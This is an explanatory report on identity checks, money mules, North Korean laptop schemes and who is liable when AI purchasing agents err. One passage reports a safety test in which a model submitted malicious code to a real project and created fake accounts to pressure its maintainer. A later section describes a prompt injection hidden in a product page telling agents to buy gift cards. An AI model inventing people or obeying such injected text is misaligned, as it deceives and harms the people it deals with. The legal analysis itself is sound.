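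The evidence comes from experiments and from counts of discovered abuse. In the experiments, researchers approached firms as customers and recorded which ones asked who they were. This shows how often a check is missing, whether or not a criminal exploits the gap. Banks, regulators and police count the false or misused accounts they discover. Their counts measure actual abuse but omit any that went unnoticed.

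### Companies for sale by email

A shell company does no business, but it can open a bank account and buy a pump. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easily a stranger could get one without saying who he was. They invented 21 consultants and used their names to send 7,466 emails to 3,773 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Each email gave ordinary reasons for wanting a company, such as lower taxes and confidentiality, and nearly all asked what identity documents the firm would need.

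The study graded replies against the FATF's rule that authorities must be able to find a company's real owner. A reply complied if the firm asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, partly complied if it asked for weaker proof, and failed if it offered a company without asking for any documents. Firms did not ask for proper identification in 48% of replies, and in 22% they asked for none at all. One seller had said in earlier correspondence that it took no information and so could give none.

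Most firms never answered. Of all the emails sent, 8.4% in the international sample and 9.2% in a separate American one led to offers that required no documents. The researchers wrote to the silent firms again with a harmless question, in case silence had been a polite way to turn away a suspicious customer, but most ignored that too. The share of replies that offered service without documents is therefore probably the better guide to how these firms treat people they are willing to deal with.

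American firms did worst by that measure. Among those that replied, 41.5% asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample, and only ten of the 1,722 American firms asked for certified ones. Sellers in tax havens were stricter than sellers in rich countries. *Anonymous shell companies* also found that firms in OECD countries complied less than those in developing countries. Many of the American sellers broke no American law, because the United States did not regulate them, but they failed to meet an international standard that it had helped to write.

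Obvious warning signs made little difference. A consultant from a country known for corruption, who worked in government procurement, got an offer without having to show documents 8.9% of the time, compared with 8.7% for a consultant from a country such as Norway or New Zealand. Sellers were somewhat warier of a customer with apparent links to terrorism, who got such an offer 5.4% of the time.

A decade later the researchers ran the test again. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compare the two rounds (the published percentages do not add up to exactly 100):

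| What happened to the email | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Offer, certified identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Offer, weaker identification required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offer, no identification required | 8.7% | 10% |

Among firms willing to sell, the share that asked for no identification rose from about 30% to about 40% over ten years. The pool of firms had changed, and Findley and colleagues warn that the differences may be too small to mean much. Still, the table shows no clear improvement, although many governments tightened their rules in that period.

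They suggest that public registers of owners, a popular reform, did little because nobody verified the entries. Britain's register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Knobel worries that an AI agent could invent a shareholder, but people have already registered invented owners. Britain began requiring new directors and controlling owners to prove their identity in November 2025, too late to affect either round.

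A 10% failure rate is less tolerable than it sounds because it is an average over firms, and a customer can choose among firms. If each email independently has a 10% chance of producing an offer with no questions, 22 emails have a 90% chance of producing at least one. An agent can write that many in under a minute. Repeated attempts therefore help the controller here, although the same formula showed that recruiting many helpers hurt him.

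Some of the firms that offered by email to set up a company might still have asked for a passport before filing the papers. The company would also need a bank account before it could pay by card.

### The same question put to banks

The researchers next tested banks. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) summarizes an experiment in which they formed shell companies and asked the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), they set up twelve companies and approached about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries that help clients get accounts.

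This time the companies were real, and research assistants wrote on their behalf under their real names. The emails varied in how risky the customer looked. Some companies came from Australia or New Zealand, some from tax havens, and some from countries with a reputation for corruption, and some emails said that the owner insisted on secrecy. A reply counted as compliant if the bank asked for proof of identity from the company's real owner. An early account, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, reports that banks answered 22.7% of 15,563 emails.

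Under international rules, banks should examine riskier customers more closely, but the banks in the study barely distinguished between customers. They rejected more of the companies that demanded secrecy or came from Pakistan, which was used to represent a terrorist-financing risk. When they were willing to go ahead, though, they did not ask risky customers for more proof. The size of the business made no significant difference either, even between $500,000 and $30 million. Findley and colleagues had asked 116 scholars to predict the results, and the scholars expected banks to be stricter with riskier customers. The researchers think banks follow fixed routines, which would explain why risk and profit had so little effect.

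The researchers' published summary compares customers and gives no overall failure rate for banks. A more useful result for the question of who controls an account is that about a third of the replies asking for identity documents did not say that the documents had to be the owner's. A bank that accepted the research assistant's passport would have correctly identified somebody who did not own the company. The researchers wrote back to clear up the ambiguity, and counted a bank as failing only if it never cleared this up.

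Nominees exploit this ambiguity, and a fixed routine is poorly suited to resolving it because working out who gives the orders takes judgment. Collecting a passport for every application, by contrast, is easy to write down and audit.

Humans sent all of these emails before ChatGPT existed. Firms have since had reasons to tighten their checks and to automate them. A bank that now receives many machine-written applications may answer fewer strangers than it did in 2021, so the old figures are a poor forecast of how an agent would fare today.

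### Real customers, someone else in control

A money mule lets someone else move money through their account, so the bank's records name the mule instead of the person controlling the account. The newest figures come from Cifas, a British nonprofit that runs the National Fraud Database, where nearly 800 banks, insurers, retailers and other members record fraud. *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (Cifas, 2026) reports more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, up 69% on a year earlier. People under 30 accounted for 57% of them.

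Some of that rise probably comes from a change in reporting. Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* reports that filings had fallen 17% in early 2025, after regulators encouraged firms to treat vulnerable customers more gently. Cifas also introduced a new category for mules in 2025, and its *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) puts that year's total at more than 22,000. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, gives a much lower figure for the same year, with 12,438 mules "disrupted" according to its members' data.

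Both totals look small beside the number of mules that banks find but don't report. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) collected figures from 25 firms, which dropped 194,084 customers as mules from January 2022 to September 2023, or about 9,200 a month. The FCA's *Firms' use of the National Fraud Database (NFD)* (2025) found that the firms had reported only 37% of these customers to the database, and one had reported 6% of its own. If 37% were still typical, the 13,000 cases from early 2026 would represent about 35,000 dropped customers.

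The database's high standard of proof explains part of the gap. A firm must show that the customer knew the money was, or might be, the proceeds of crime. The count therefore often leaves out people who lent an account without asking what it was for, which is how many RentAHuman workers would describe themselves.

Better checks on new customers would miss most mule accounts, which criminals use to move stolen money. Westmore and Owen (2025), in *Following the Fraud*, studied money leaving known mule accounts at Lloyds, a large British bank. About 60% of the accounts were more than a year old and about 20% were more than five years old. The bank had checked these customers' identities long before anyone else took control of their accounts. More than half of the money left within an hour of arriving, and nearly a fifth of the outgoing payments were debit card purchases. These figures come from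 one bank, and Westmore and Owen suspect newer payment firms are more exposed.

In 2023, police forces from 26 countries working with Europol, the European Union's police agency, identified 10,759 money mules and 474 recruiters, according to the European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*. That is about 23 mules for every recruiter, and a recruiter may also be working for someone else.

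All of these counts begin with stolen money. A fraud victim complains, or a bank notices funds moving quickly through an account, and this leads to the mule. But if the nursery owner's acquaintance lends her his card, her agent buys a $900 pump with it, and she pays him back in cash, the seller has been paid and nobody has anything to report. If borrowed accounts are mostly used this way, the mule figures miss nearly all of them, and no other official count would include them.

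### Stolen and invented customers

When an identity is stolen, the victim may complain. Cifas recorded nearly 130,000 cases of identity fraud in the first half of 2026, and 68% of them targeted bank accounts or payment cards. It recorded more than 242,000 cases in all of 2025, including more than 63,000 that involved bank accounts.

These cases include attempts that members stopped, so not all of them are failed checks. UK Finance counts only cases in which somebody lost money. By that count, criminals opened 21,141 card accounts in other people's names in 2025, 13% fewer than the year before. Neither body compares its figure with the number of honest applications, so neither gives a failure rate.

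Fraud figures give a rough error rate for card purchases. In 2025 British banks confirmed about 3.2 million cases in which someone used stolen card details to buy something online, by phone or by mail, with an average loss of £132. Fraud of every kind on British cards came to about 5.7 pence for each £100 spent. Banks say they stopped 70 pence of every pound that criminals tried to take without the account holder's authority, though they can only count the attempts they recognized.

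American figures come from complaints. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and its partner agencies received 1,358,253 reports of identity theft in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024, according to Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*. Of these, 597,770 involved credit cards, including both hijacked and new accounts, and 114,244 involved bank accounts. Nobody verifies most complaints, and some victims don't yet know their identity has been stolen. An FTC official told The Spokesman-Review, in *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, that reported fraud losses are just a fraction of the real ones because many people never report them. Identity theft is probably underreported too.

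Synthetic identities are the hardest to count because lenders may well record their unpaid debts as ordinary bad loans. A 2019 Federal Reserve paper cited research by ID Analytics, a fraud-detection company, which found that conventional fraud models missed 85% to 95% of the applicants it considered likely to be synthetic. The figure deserves some suspicion because the company sold a competing detection method and used its own model to classify applicants as synthetic.

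AI has made false documents easier to produce, but official bodies have not yet measured the trend. In November 2024 FinCEN warned banks that it had seen more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023, often involving altered or AI-generated identity documents. Cifas reported growing concern about the same thing in August 2026, but neither gave a count. Such warnings are based only on forgeries that someone suspected, so they can't show how many passed identity checks.

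FinCEN found that about 1.6 million of the suspicious-activity reports American financial firms filed in 2021, or 42%, related to identity. These reports record suspicions, and one fraud can produce several, so the figures give only a rough idea of the scale of the wider problem.

### The laptops in Arizona

North Korean remote workers are the best-documented human parallel to AI agents that use someone else's name. They can do their entire job on a computer, but they lack an American identity, bank account and address, so they get all three from other people.

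Christina Chapman, the Arizona woman who went to prison for hosting the laptops, supplied the address. According to the charges against her, a stranger contacted her on LinkedIn in 2020 and asked her to be the American face of a company. For the next three years, employers hired people they believed were Americans and sent the work computers to her home. When the Justice Department announced her sentence, it said the scheme had brought in more than $17 million and defrauded businesses including a major television network, an aerospace manufacturer and a carmaker.

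Chapman kept notes on which employer and which stolen identity went with each computer. She sent 49 devices abroad, including several to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Wages went into her own bank accounts, and she forwarded money overseas.

Employers also reported the workers' pay to the tax authorities under the victims' names. By the time prosecutors announced the charges in May 2024, they had found false tax liabilities for more than 35 people and more than 100 instances of false information being sent to the Department of Homeland Security. The payroll, tax and Homeland Security records all copied the same stolen details, so a name that appeared in all three looked better established than it was.

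In a sense, the delivery address exposed her, because it was the one detail that had to be true. Federal agents searched her home in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops. She pleaded guilty in February 2025. The court sent her to prison and ordered her to forfeit $284,555.92 meant for the North Koreans and pay another $176,850. The two sums total less than 3% of what the scheme earned.

Prosecutors charged three of the workers under aliases, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information about them, but they were still at large when Chapman went to prison. In a separate case in December 2024, a grand jury in St. Louis indicted 14 North Koreans over a scheme that prosecutors say earned at least $88 million in about six years. Records eventually allowed investigators to identify the people in charge, but there was no way to arrest them in North Korea or China. In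 the deterrence product, the chance of holding them responsible was therefore close to zero.

Investigators sometimes identify people beyond the helper at the address. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who supplied overseas workers with other people's identities, pleaded guilty in Washington in November 2025 after his arrest in Poland. The same month, three American men pleaded guilty in Georgia to lending their own identities and keeping laptops at home. Employers had paid about $1.28 million in salaries under the men's names. One, a soldier at the time, received at least $51,397. The other two received only about $3,500 and $4,500.

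These workers are an imperfect parallel for AI agents because they faced employers' checks, which differ from a bank's, and had a government's support and years to practice. An agent might be more patient and cheaper to run, but nobody has shown that one can keep up a false identity through months of dealings with the same firm.

### Fake accounts in a safety test

An AI model has invented people on a real platform at least once. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and its safeguards against hacking switched off. According to the institute's October report, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

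The incident is stronger evidence than the simulation in which an agent invented a birthday and an address to collect a tip, because the platform and the maintainer were real. It is evidence that a capable model may use invented people when they help with a task. But the accounts were on a software platform and required no bank check, so the incident doesn't indicate that the model could have persuaded a bank to open an account for an invented person.

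### From counts to a share

How often identity checks fail depends on who runs them and which customers they cover. The British card figure suggests stolen cards account for well under 0.1% of spending. Even if the true figure were several times higher, and borrowed cards were as common as stolen ones, the nursery owner's bank would have the right name for nearly all the purchases it handled. For ordinary buyers, the 90% in the deterrence example was probably too low.

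Police and courts, however, are interested in harmful purchases, and people who plan harm have more reason to use another name. Let *b* be the share of all purchases made under the wrong name, and let *h* be how many times likelier such a purchase is to be harmful than an ordinary one. The share of harmful purchases under the wrong name is then

*bh ÷ (bh + 1 − b)*

Card fraud accounts for 0.057% of British card spending. If the same share of purchases is made under the wrong name, and those purchases are a hundred times more likely than others to be harmful, they make up about 5% of harmful purchases. If they are a thousand times more likely to be harmful, they make up 36%. Nobody has measured how much more likely they are, so a person who trusts tracing and a person who doubts it can accept the same fraud statistics and still disagree about how often harmful purchases are traced to the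 wrong person.

The experiments help answer the narrower question of what happens when someone looks for a weak check. In 2020–21, about a quarter of the company sellers who replied wanted no identification. Anyone prepared to keep asking would have found such a seller, so the industry's average strictness hardly mattered to them. Banks faced stricter legal requirements than company sellers, but the replies that didn't specify whose passport the bank wanted suggest that a nominee's would often have been enough.

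None of this evidence shows whether agents already hold accounts with no human behind them. Fraud databases sort cases by what happened to the account, such as theft, takeover or misuse by the real customer, and have no category for an account that software controls on its own. A bank that found one would probably record it as identity fraud by an unknown person. Both the lack of reported cases and the rise in identity fraud are therefore weak evidence about whether such accounts exist.

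Researchers could fill part of this gap fairly easily by repeating the bank experiment with agents writing the emails and answering the follow-up questions on behalf of real, lawfully owned companies. Half of the agents could say they were software. Comparing the replies would show whether banks treat an agent differently when they know what it is, and how often they ask for the human who owns the company.

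## When the account holder answers for what the agent did

Suppose nobody disputes that the nursery owner holds the account and set up the agent. Whether she is responsible for what the agent bought still depends on who is bringing a claim or charge, and why. If the supplier seeks payment, whether she knew about the order mostly doesn't matter under contract law. If she seeks a refund from her bank, the outcome under consumer-protection law depends on who started the payment and whether she had allowed them to. A prosecutor usually has to prove what she knew or intended.

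Responsibility for what an agent did may fall on nobody. If the nursery owner had been careful, for example, the beekeeper might have no one to hold responsible. Some lawyers disagree and think somebody must always be responsible. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports an analysis by the firm Gamma Law, which reasons that courts cannot order software to pay damages, so responsibility has to fall on a user, a developer, a platform or some other legal person.

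### Blaming the software

A business that deals with the public through software is unlikely to escape responsibility by blaming the software. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the website ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

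Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The member found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

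The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a false statement rather than a purchase. But the nursery's owner would be in roughly the airline's position if the agent wrongly told the supplier that someone would be there to unload a pallet on Friday and the supplier paid for a wasted trip.

American courts have so far dealt with shopping agents mainly in disputes over whether the agents may enter a website. In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ordered the AI company Perplexity to keep its Comet browser out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts while Amazon's lawsuit continued. The judge found strong evidence that Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit's remark in August that a person does the "accessing" came in the same dispute. The dispute doesn't settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing, but it raises the possibility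 that an account holder's permission is not enough to let an agent into a website. In October, several banks took that position about their own websites.

### October: banks shut agents out

Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant, in September 2026. In one week in October, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all said that outside agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was already turning Muse away dozens of times a week.

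*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports the banks' different reasons. On its quarterly results call, JPMorgan warned of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. Bank of America told CNBC on October 14 that its limits would stay until it worked out who is liable for payments an AI authorizes. It wanted a human to approve any money leaving an account, and it worried about customers being unable to trace where an agent had sent their funds. Citi said it was protecting customers' accounts and information, though it still let some outside services read account data.

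The banks also have deposits to protect. American checking accounts pay 0.1% on average, and the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warned in a report that assistants could sweep idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $10,000 in checking would gain at least $320 a year. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half of what they earn. JPMorgan is also building its own tool to sweep customers' cash.

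It is hard to tell from the blocks whether the banks care more about liability or about keeping deposits. When an agent moves its owner's money to a savings account at another bank, the first bank loses a deposit but probably won't face a dispute. When an agent pays an unknown shop, a dispute is more likely, but the lost deposit is usually too small to matter. A bank that cared only about liability could block just the shop payment, and one that cared only about deposits could block just the savings transfer, but these banks blocked both. Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, and officials think the law may need clarifying.

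### November: banks change the terms

A block works only if the bank can recognize the agent. An agent that uses the customer's own browser and password may look just like the customer, which is one reason a bank might also want protection in its contract.

Citi rewrote its online terms in the week before November 21. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* that JPMorgan and Bank of America had already changed theirs, that PNC and Citizens had joined them, and that Wells Fargo's new terms would take effect on November 24. By the end of the month, the three largest of these banks were warning customers that they could have to pay for an agent's mistakes, according to the Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026).

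A new Section H in Citi's online user agreement cautions customers against letting any outside AI agent into their accounts. If a customer does so, Citi will treat "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". The customer is responsible for monitoring the agent and for its misreadings and unintended actions. Citi accepts no duty to investigate, even if the agent did the opposite of what the customer told it.

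Under the same section, if the credentials a customer gave to an agent are "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed", Citi will also consider anything anyone does with them to be authorized. If a thief stole the credentials from the agent's provider, Citi would therefore treat the thief's transactions as authorized by the customer.

Citi can reasonably defend some of this. It did not choose the agent, has no contract with the agent's maker, and cannot see what the customer told the agent to do. The customer can at least pick a different agent or give it less access. But she probably cannot inspect the software any better than Citi can, and customers don't negotiate the terms of a checking account. Section H also exempts AI tools that Citi provides through its website and app.

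The section covers only agents that log in to Citi's website or app with what Citi calls "Online Credentials", such as a user ID and password, which is narrower than the headlines suggest. The nursery's agent typed a card number into a pump supplier's checkout form and never visited the bank's website, so it isn't obvious that the October blocks or Section H would apply to that order. They would apply if the agent paid the supplier by transfer through the bank's website.

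### What Regulation E protects

Federal law also overrides any bank terms that conflict with it. Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation E, which implements the act, and publishes official comments on the regulation.

The regulation limits what a consumer can lose when someone else takes money from her account without authority. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets the limits according to how quickly she reports a lost or stolen card or code. If she tells the bank within two business days of learning about the loss, she loses at most $50. If she takes longer, let *T₁* be the amount taken before those two days ran out, and *T₂* the amount taken afterwards that the bank can show a prompt report would have prevented. She then owes

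*the smaller of $500 and (L + T₂), where L is the smaller of $50 and T₁*

CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* gives the example of a consumer whose card is stolen on Monday and who knows it that day but doesn't report it until Friday. She owes $500 if the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, but only $150 if he takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday. If an unauthorized transfer appears on her statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days of the bank sending the statement, she can also be liable, without a cap, for any later transfers that a report would have prevented.

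Carelessness does not raise these limits. A consumer who writes her PIN on her debit card has the same protection as one who memorizes it, and the bank cannot use a contract to make her pay more. The bank must prove that a transfer was authorized.

All this applies to personal accounts. A nursery that pays from a business account is outside Regulation E, and the pump order went on a credit card, which comes under Regulation Z. The protection therefore depends on how the agent happens to pay:

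| How the agent pays | Main American rules | What the owner can lose if a stranger uses the account |
|---|---|---|
| Personal debit card or checking account | Regulation E | $50 if she reports promptly, more if she delays |
| Credit card, usually including a small firm's | Regulation Z | $50 |
| Business bank account | State commercial law and the bank's terms | Possibly everything |
| Stablecoins from a self-held wallet | Unsettled | Probably everything |

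The card networks promise more than the law requires. They have voluntarily reduced the cardholder's liability for unauthorized payments to zero, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks. The paper warns that agents seeking lower fees may route payments through newer systems that make no such promise. An agent that saved the owner 2% on a pump could lose her the right to a refund without her noticing.

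### Whether software is someone she gave the card to

These limits apply only if the payment was unauthorized. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* defines a transfer as unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiated it without "actual authority" and the consumer received no benefit from it.

An exception applies when the consumer gave someone else her card or code. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* gives the example of a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer is "fully liable" for what that person spends until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use the account. If a man lends his daughter a debit card for groceries and she buys a guitar, his bank doesn't have to refund the purchase.

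The exception applies to a person, which CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines as "a natural person or an organization". Software is neither, so the exception may not cover the nursery owner's agent, even though she gave it a card number and it overspent. Most of the uncertainty comes from this gap. The bankers' white paper leaves open whether a consumer who lets an agent into her account has "provided" an access device at all.

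A court could fill the gap in at least three ways. It could treat the agent as a person, like the daughter with the guitar. It could treat the agent as a tool, as contract law does, and conclude that the consumer herself initiated the payment. Or it could find that the consumer gave her card to the company that runs the agent, since a company is an organization and therefore a person.

If an agent simply makes a mistake, the choice hardly matters, because the consumer pays under all three readings. If the agent is like the daughter, the exception applies. If it is a tool, nobody other than the consumer initiated the transfer, so the transfer doesn't meet the first part of the definition. If the company is the person, it exceeded its authority and the exception applies again. A consumer who argues that the exception can't cover software because software isn't a person would still have to say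 who else started the payment, since the definition also requires a person.

### Ten pumps instead of one

Suppose the agent misreads a field on the supplier's order form and buys ten pumps for $9,000. The owner is still bound by the contract, and she would find it harder to get out of than an order for ninety pumps. Ten pumps could be a sensible purchase for a business with ten greenhouses, so the supplier would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

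Her bank probably owes her nothing either. Even if she had used a personal debit card, the mistake would not be an unauthorized transfer under any of the three readings. She would also have trouble meeting the requirement that she received no benefit, since she has ten working pumps. Lande (2026), a lawyer who writes for banks, discusses the same problem in *New Reg E Liability*, using the example of an AI system that ordered 260 chicken nuggets for $222 at a McDonald's. Lande asks whether a consumer could say that someone tricked her into handing over her card by implying that the agent would never place such an order. That argument seems weak unless the agent's seller knew it was unreliable and hid the fact.

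Regulation E also lets consumers dispute an "incorrect" transfer, even one they authorized. But the bank sent the supplier exactly the amount the supplier charged. The error was in the order, which the bank had no part in placing.

The owner could still try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent. People at a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many consumers would recover small losses this way. Suing takes time and money, and providers' terms commonly require arbitration and rule out class actions. The owner's best remedy is probably the pump supplier's returns policy. If she sends back nine pumps and pays a 15% restocking fee, the mistake costs her $1,215 plus freight.

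That outcome is defensible because she could have capped the agent's spending at $1,000 more easily than the bank or the supplier could have. It would be harder to defend if the provider had advertised the agent as safe to leave unattended.

### A hijacked agent

A hijacking can happen in two ways that look the same on a bank statement. In the simpler one, a thief breaks into the server where the agent runs, copies the owner's debit card details, and spends $900. The CFPB's guidance covers a nearly identical case, in which a hacker steals a consumer's account details from the computers of a business she shared them with. The transfer is unauthorized, so the usual limits on liability apply.

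Citi's clause on leaked credentials says the opposite about logins. The Act says that no agreement may waive a consumer's rights under it, and the CFPB adds that a contract that attempts such a waiver violates the Act. Section H includes the words "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law" in its sentence about an agent's errors and excesses, but not in its sentence about leaked credentials. Citi could argue that a customer who accepted the terms gave actual authority to anyone who ends up with her password, but a court would probably doubt that she had authorized a thief. The FAQs are guidance from 2021 and don't bind a court, though the official comments similarly oppose raising a consumer's liability by contract.

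An unenforceable clause may still deter customers from asking for a refund. The same clause may be enforceable against business customers, whom Regulation E does not protect. Citi's terms already make business customers responsible for unauthorized access by employees or "by third parties".

In the other kind of hijacking, an attacker tricks the agent without stealing the card details. The attacker hides an instruction in a product page for any agent that reads it to buy $900 of gift cards and email the codes to a certain address. The nursery's agent follows the instruction, using the card that its owner lawfully gave it.

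Here the three readings lead to different results. If the agent is like a family member, a con artist has tricked someone with permission to use the card, and the owner is probably liable for the payment. If the agent is a tool, a court could rule for or against the owner. It could find that the attacker initiated the payment by operating her tool, much as a thief might use the payment app on a hacked phone, which the CFPB treats as unauthorized. Or it could compare her to a consumer whom a scammer talks into sending money. Regulation E generally does not protect that consumer, because she made the transfer herself.

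A similar question arises for credit cards under Regulation Z, which protects a cardholder unless the user had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority depends on what the cardholder led others to believe, and someone who stores her card with a shopping agent has arguably led every shop to believe that the agent may use it. According to the bankers' paper, the answer is unclear at best.

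It also cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a man had received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user of his credit card. The court held that he could not call the charges unauthorized, even if a stranger had made them, because he had benefited from the arrangement. A worker who rents an account to an agent could lose the protection of the $50 limit in the same way.

Proof may be a bigger problem than definitions. The bank must prove that a payment was authorized, but the agent's logs belong to its owner or to the company that runs it. An owner who regrets a purchase could say that hidden text misled the agent, and her bank would have little to check this against. Banks have good reason to fear this, whatever they think about deposits. Ant has promised to cover losses from malicious prompts, so at least one payments company thinks it can price the risk, but Ant can also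 monitor the agents that use its accounts.

### A stolen pump

Suppose instead that the owner told the agent to keep repair costs down. The agent buys the $900 pump for $200 on a resale website, and the police later establish that someone had stolen it from a farm. The owner never asked the agent to buy stolen property.

Civil law gives her little protection. A thief generally cannot pass on ownership, so the farmer can take the pump back from her even though she bought it honestly. If she has damaged or resold it, she may owe him its value, whether or not she knew it was stolen. She is left with a claim for $200 against a seller who has probably disappeared.

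A prosecutor would have difficulty convicting the owner because she knew nothing about the sale. Receiving stolen property is typically a crime only for someone who knows that the goods are stolen or, in some states, believes that they probably are. The same difficulty arises with most serious offenses an agent might become involved in, including drug offenses and money laundering, because they require knowledge or intent.

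The agent's log, however, might include a note that the price was suspiciously low and that the seller had filed off the serial number. If an employee had written this, a court could attribute his knowledge to the company he worked for, but that rule covers agents in the legal sense, who have to be persons. If the software is a tool, the log is more like an unread letter in the owner's filing cabinet. Classifying the software as a tool therefore binds her firmly to the agent's contracts but makes it harder to convict her for what the agent did.

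She cannot rely on not knowing if she deliberately avoided finding out. American courts treat willful blindness as knowledge when someone believes that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. An owner who noticed several oddly cheap parts and then told the agent to stop reporting where it bought them would risk being treated as having known, while an owner who just never read the logs probably would not.

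An agent also does not protect someone who sets out to commit a crime. Under federal law, a person who willfully causes another to do something criminal is as guilty as if he had done it himself, and there is little reason to think that using a program would change that. A fence who tells his agent to find stolen pumps has the required intent, and the chat history would help prove it. The difficulty arises only with purchases that nobody wanted.

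Many money mules say they thought they had a job processing payments, and some are telling the truth. American authorities therefore often send a suspected mule a warning letter before bringing charges. A mule who carries on after receiving it can no longer plausibly claim ignorance. Christina Chapman could not plausibly claim ignorance even without a letter, because she kept notes on which stolen identity went with which laptop.

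A warning could work the same way for agents. If the police tell the nursery owner that her agent has bought a stolen pump and it then buys another, a jury would see the second purchase very differently. Her criminal liability is likely to begin with that warning, whereas under Regulation E, a consumer who warns her bank about someone she gave her card to stops being liable for what that person spends.

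Some offenses do not require knowledge. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president because rats had got into a food warehouse. He had delegated the cleaning, but he had the power to prevent the problem and did not. He was fined $250. Legislators could write similar offenses for people who run purchasing agents, making supervision matter more than knowledge. They would probably have to keep the penalties low, because a long prison sentence for something the defendant did not know about strikes most people as unjust.

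### A judgment that nobody can collect

Even an owner who is clearly liable may not pay. If the nursery goes bankrupt, creditors with a claim on specific property take that property first, and the beekeeper whose hives the nursery's agent killed shares what is left with the other creditors. If the owner is bankrupt, the court can cancel most of her debts, including damages for ordinary carelessness, though generally not debts from fraud. The pump supplier is better off than the beekeeper because its card payment has gone through, and the bank that issued the card now bears the risk that the owner won't repay.

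An owner who lives abroad is harder to hold to account. The United States has no general treaty under which other countries enforce its civil judgments, so a supplier who won in Ohio would have to ask a court in the owner's country to recognize the judgment. Hardly any supplier would do that over $8,100 worth of unwanted pumps. Criminal cases need extradition, which usually requires a treaty and conduct that is a crime in both countries, and some countries will not hand over their own citizens. Knowing a person's correct name is of little use when the person is out of reach, as the case of the North Korean programmers showed.

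An agent can keep buying things after its owner has died, when she can no longer supervise it or be prosecuted for what it does. A human assistant normally loses the authority to buy things for an employer who has died, at least once he hears about it, but software may not detect the death. If the nursery owner died in March, her agent could keep ordering parts until somebody canceled the card or shut down the server. Her estate owes what she owed when she died, but creditors have to claim it by a deadline that may be only a few months away. It is less clear who owes for orders placed after her death. An executor who kept the agent running would probably be the one using it, and the estate might then be bound. If no one knew that it was running, a court would have trouble finding a buyer at all.

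### What a court or regulator would have to decide

Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer-protection law and lead to litigation. A case about ten pumps would probably not settle much, since the owner loses however the law is read. A more useful case would be one where hidden text on a web page led an agent to pay from a personal account, and the bank refused a refund. The judge would have to decide who "initiated" the payment when an attacker wrote the instruction and an agent followed it while the consumer was asleep.

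Treating an agent as its owner's tool, and anyone who takes control of it as a person other than the consumer, best fits the existing rules. Owners would then pay for the agent's ordinary mistakes, and could limit their losses by capping what it spends. Banks would cover most thefts from consumers, as they do now. However, the line between a mistake and a hijacking is not always clear. An agent that acts on a dishonest advertisement has made a mistake, while one that follows a hidden command is arguably no longer under its owner's control, and some web pages will fall between the two.

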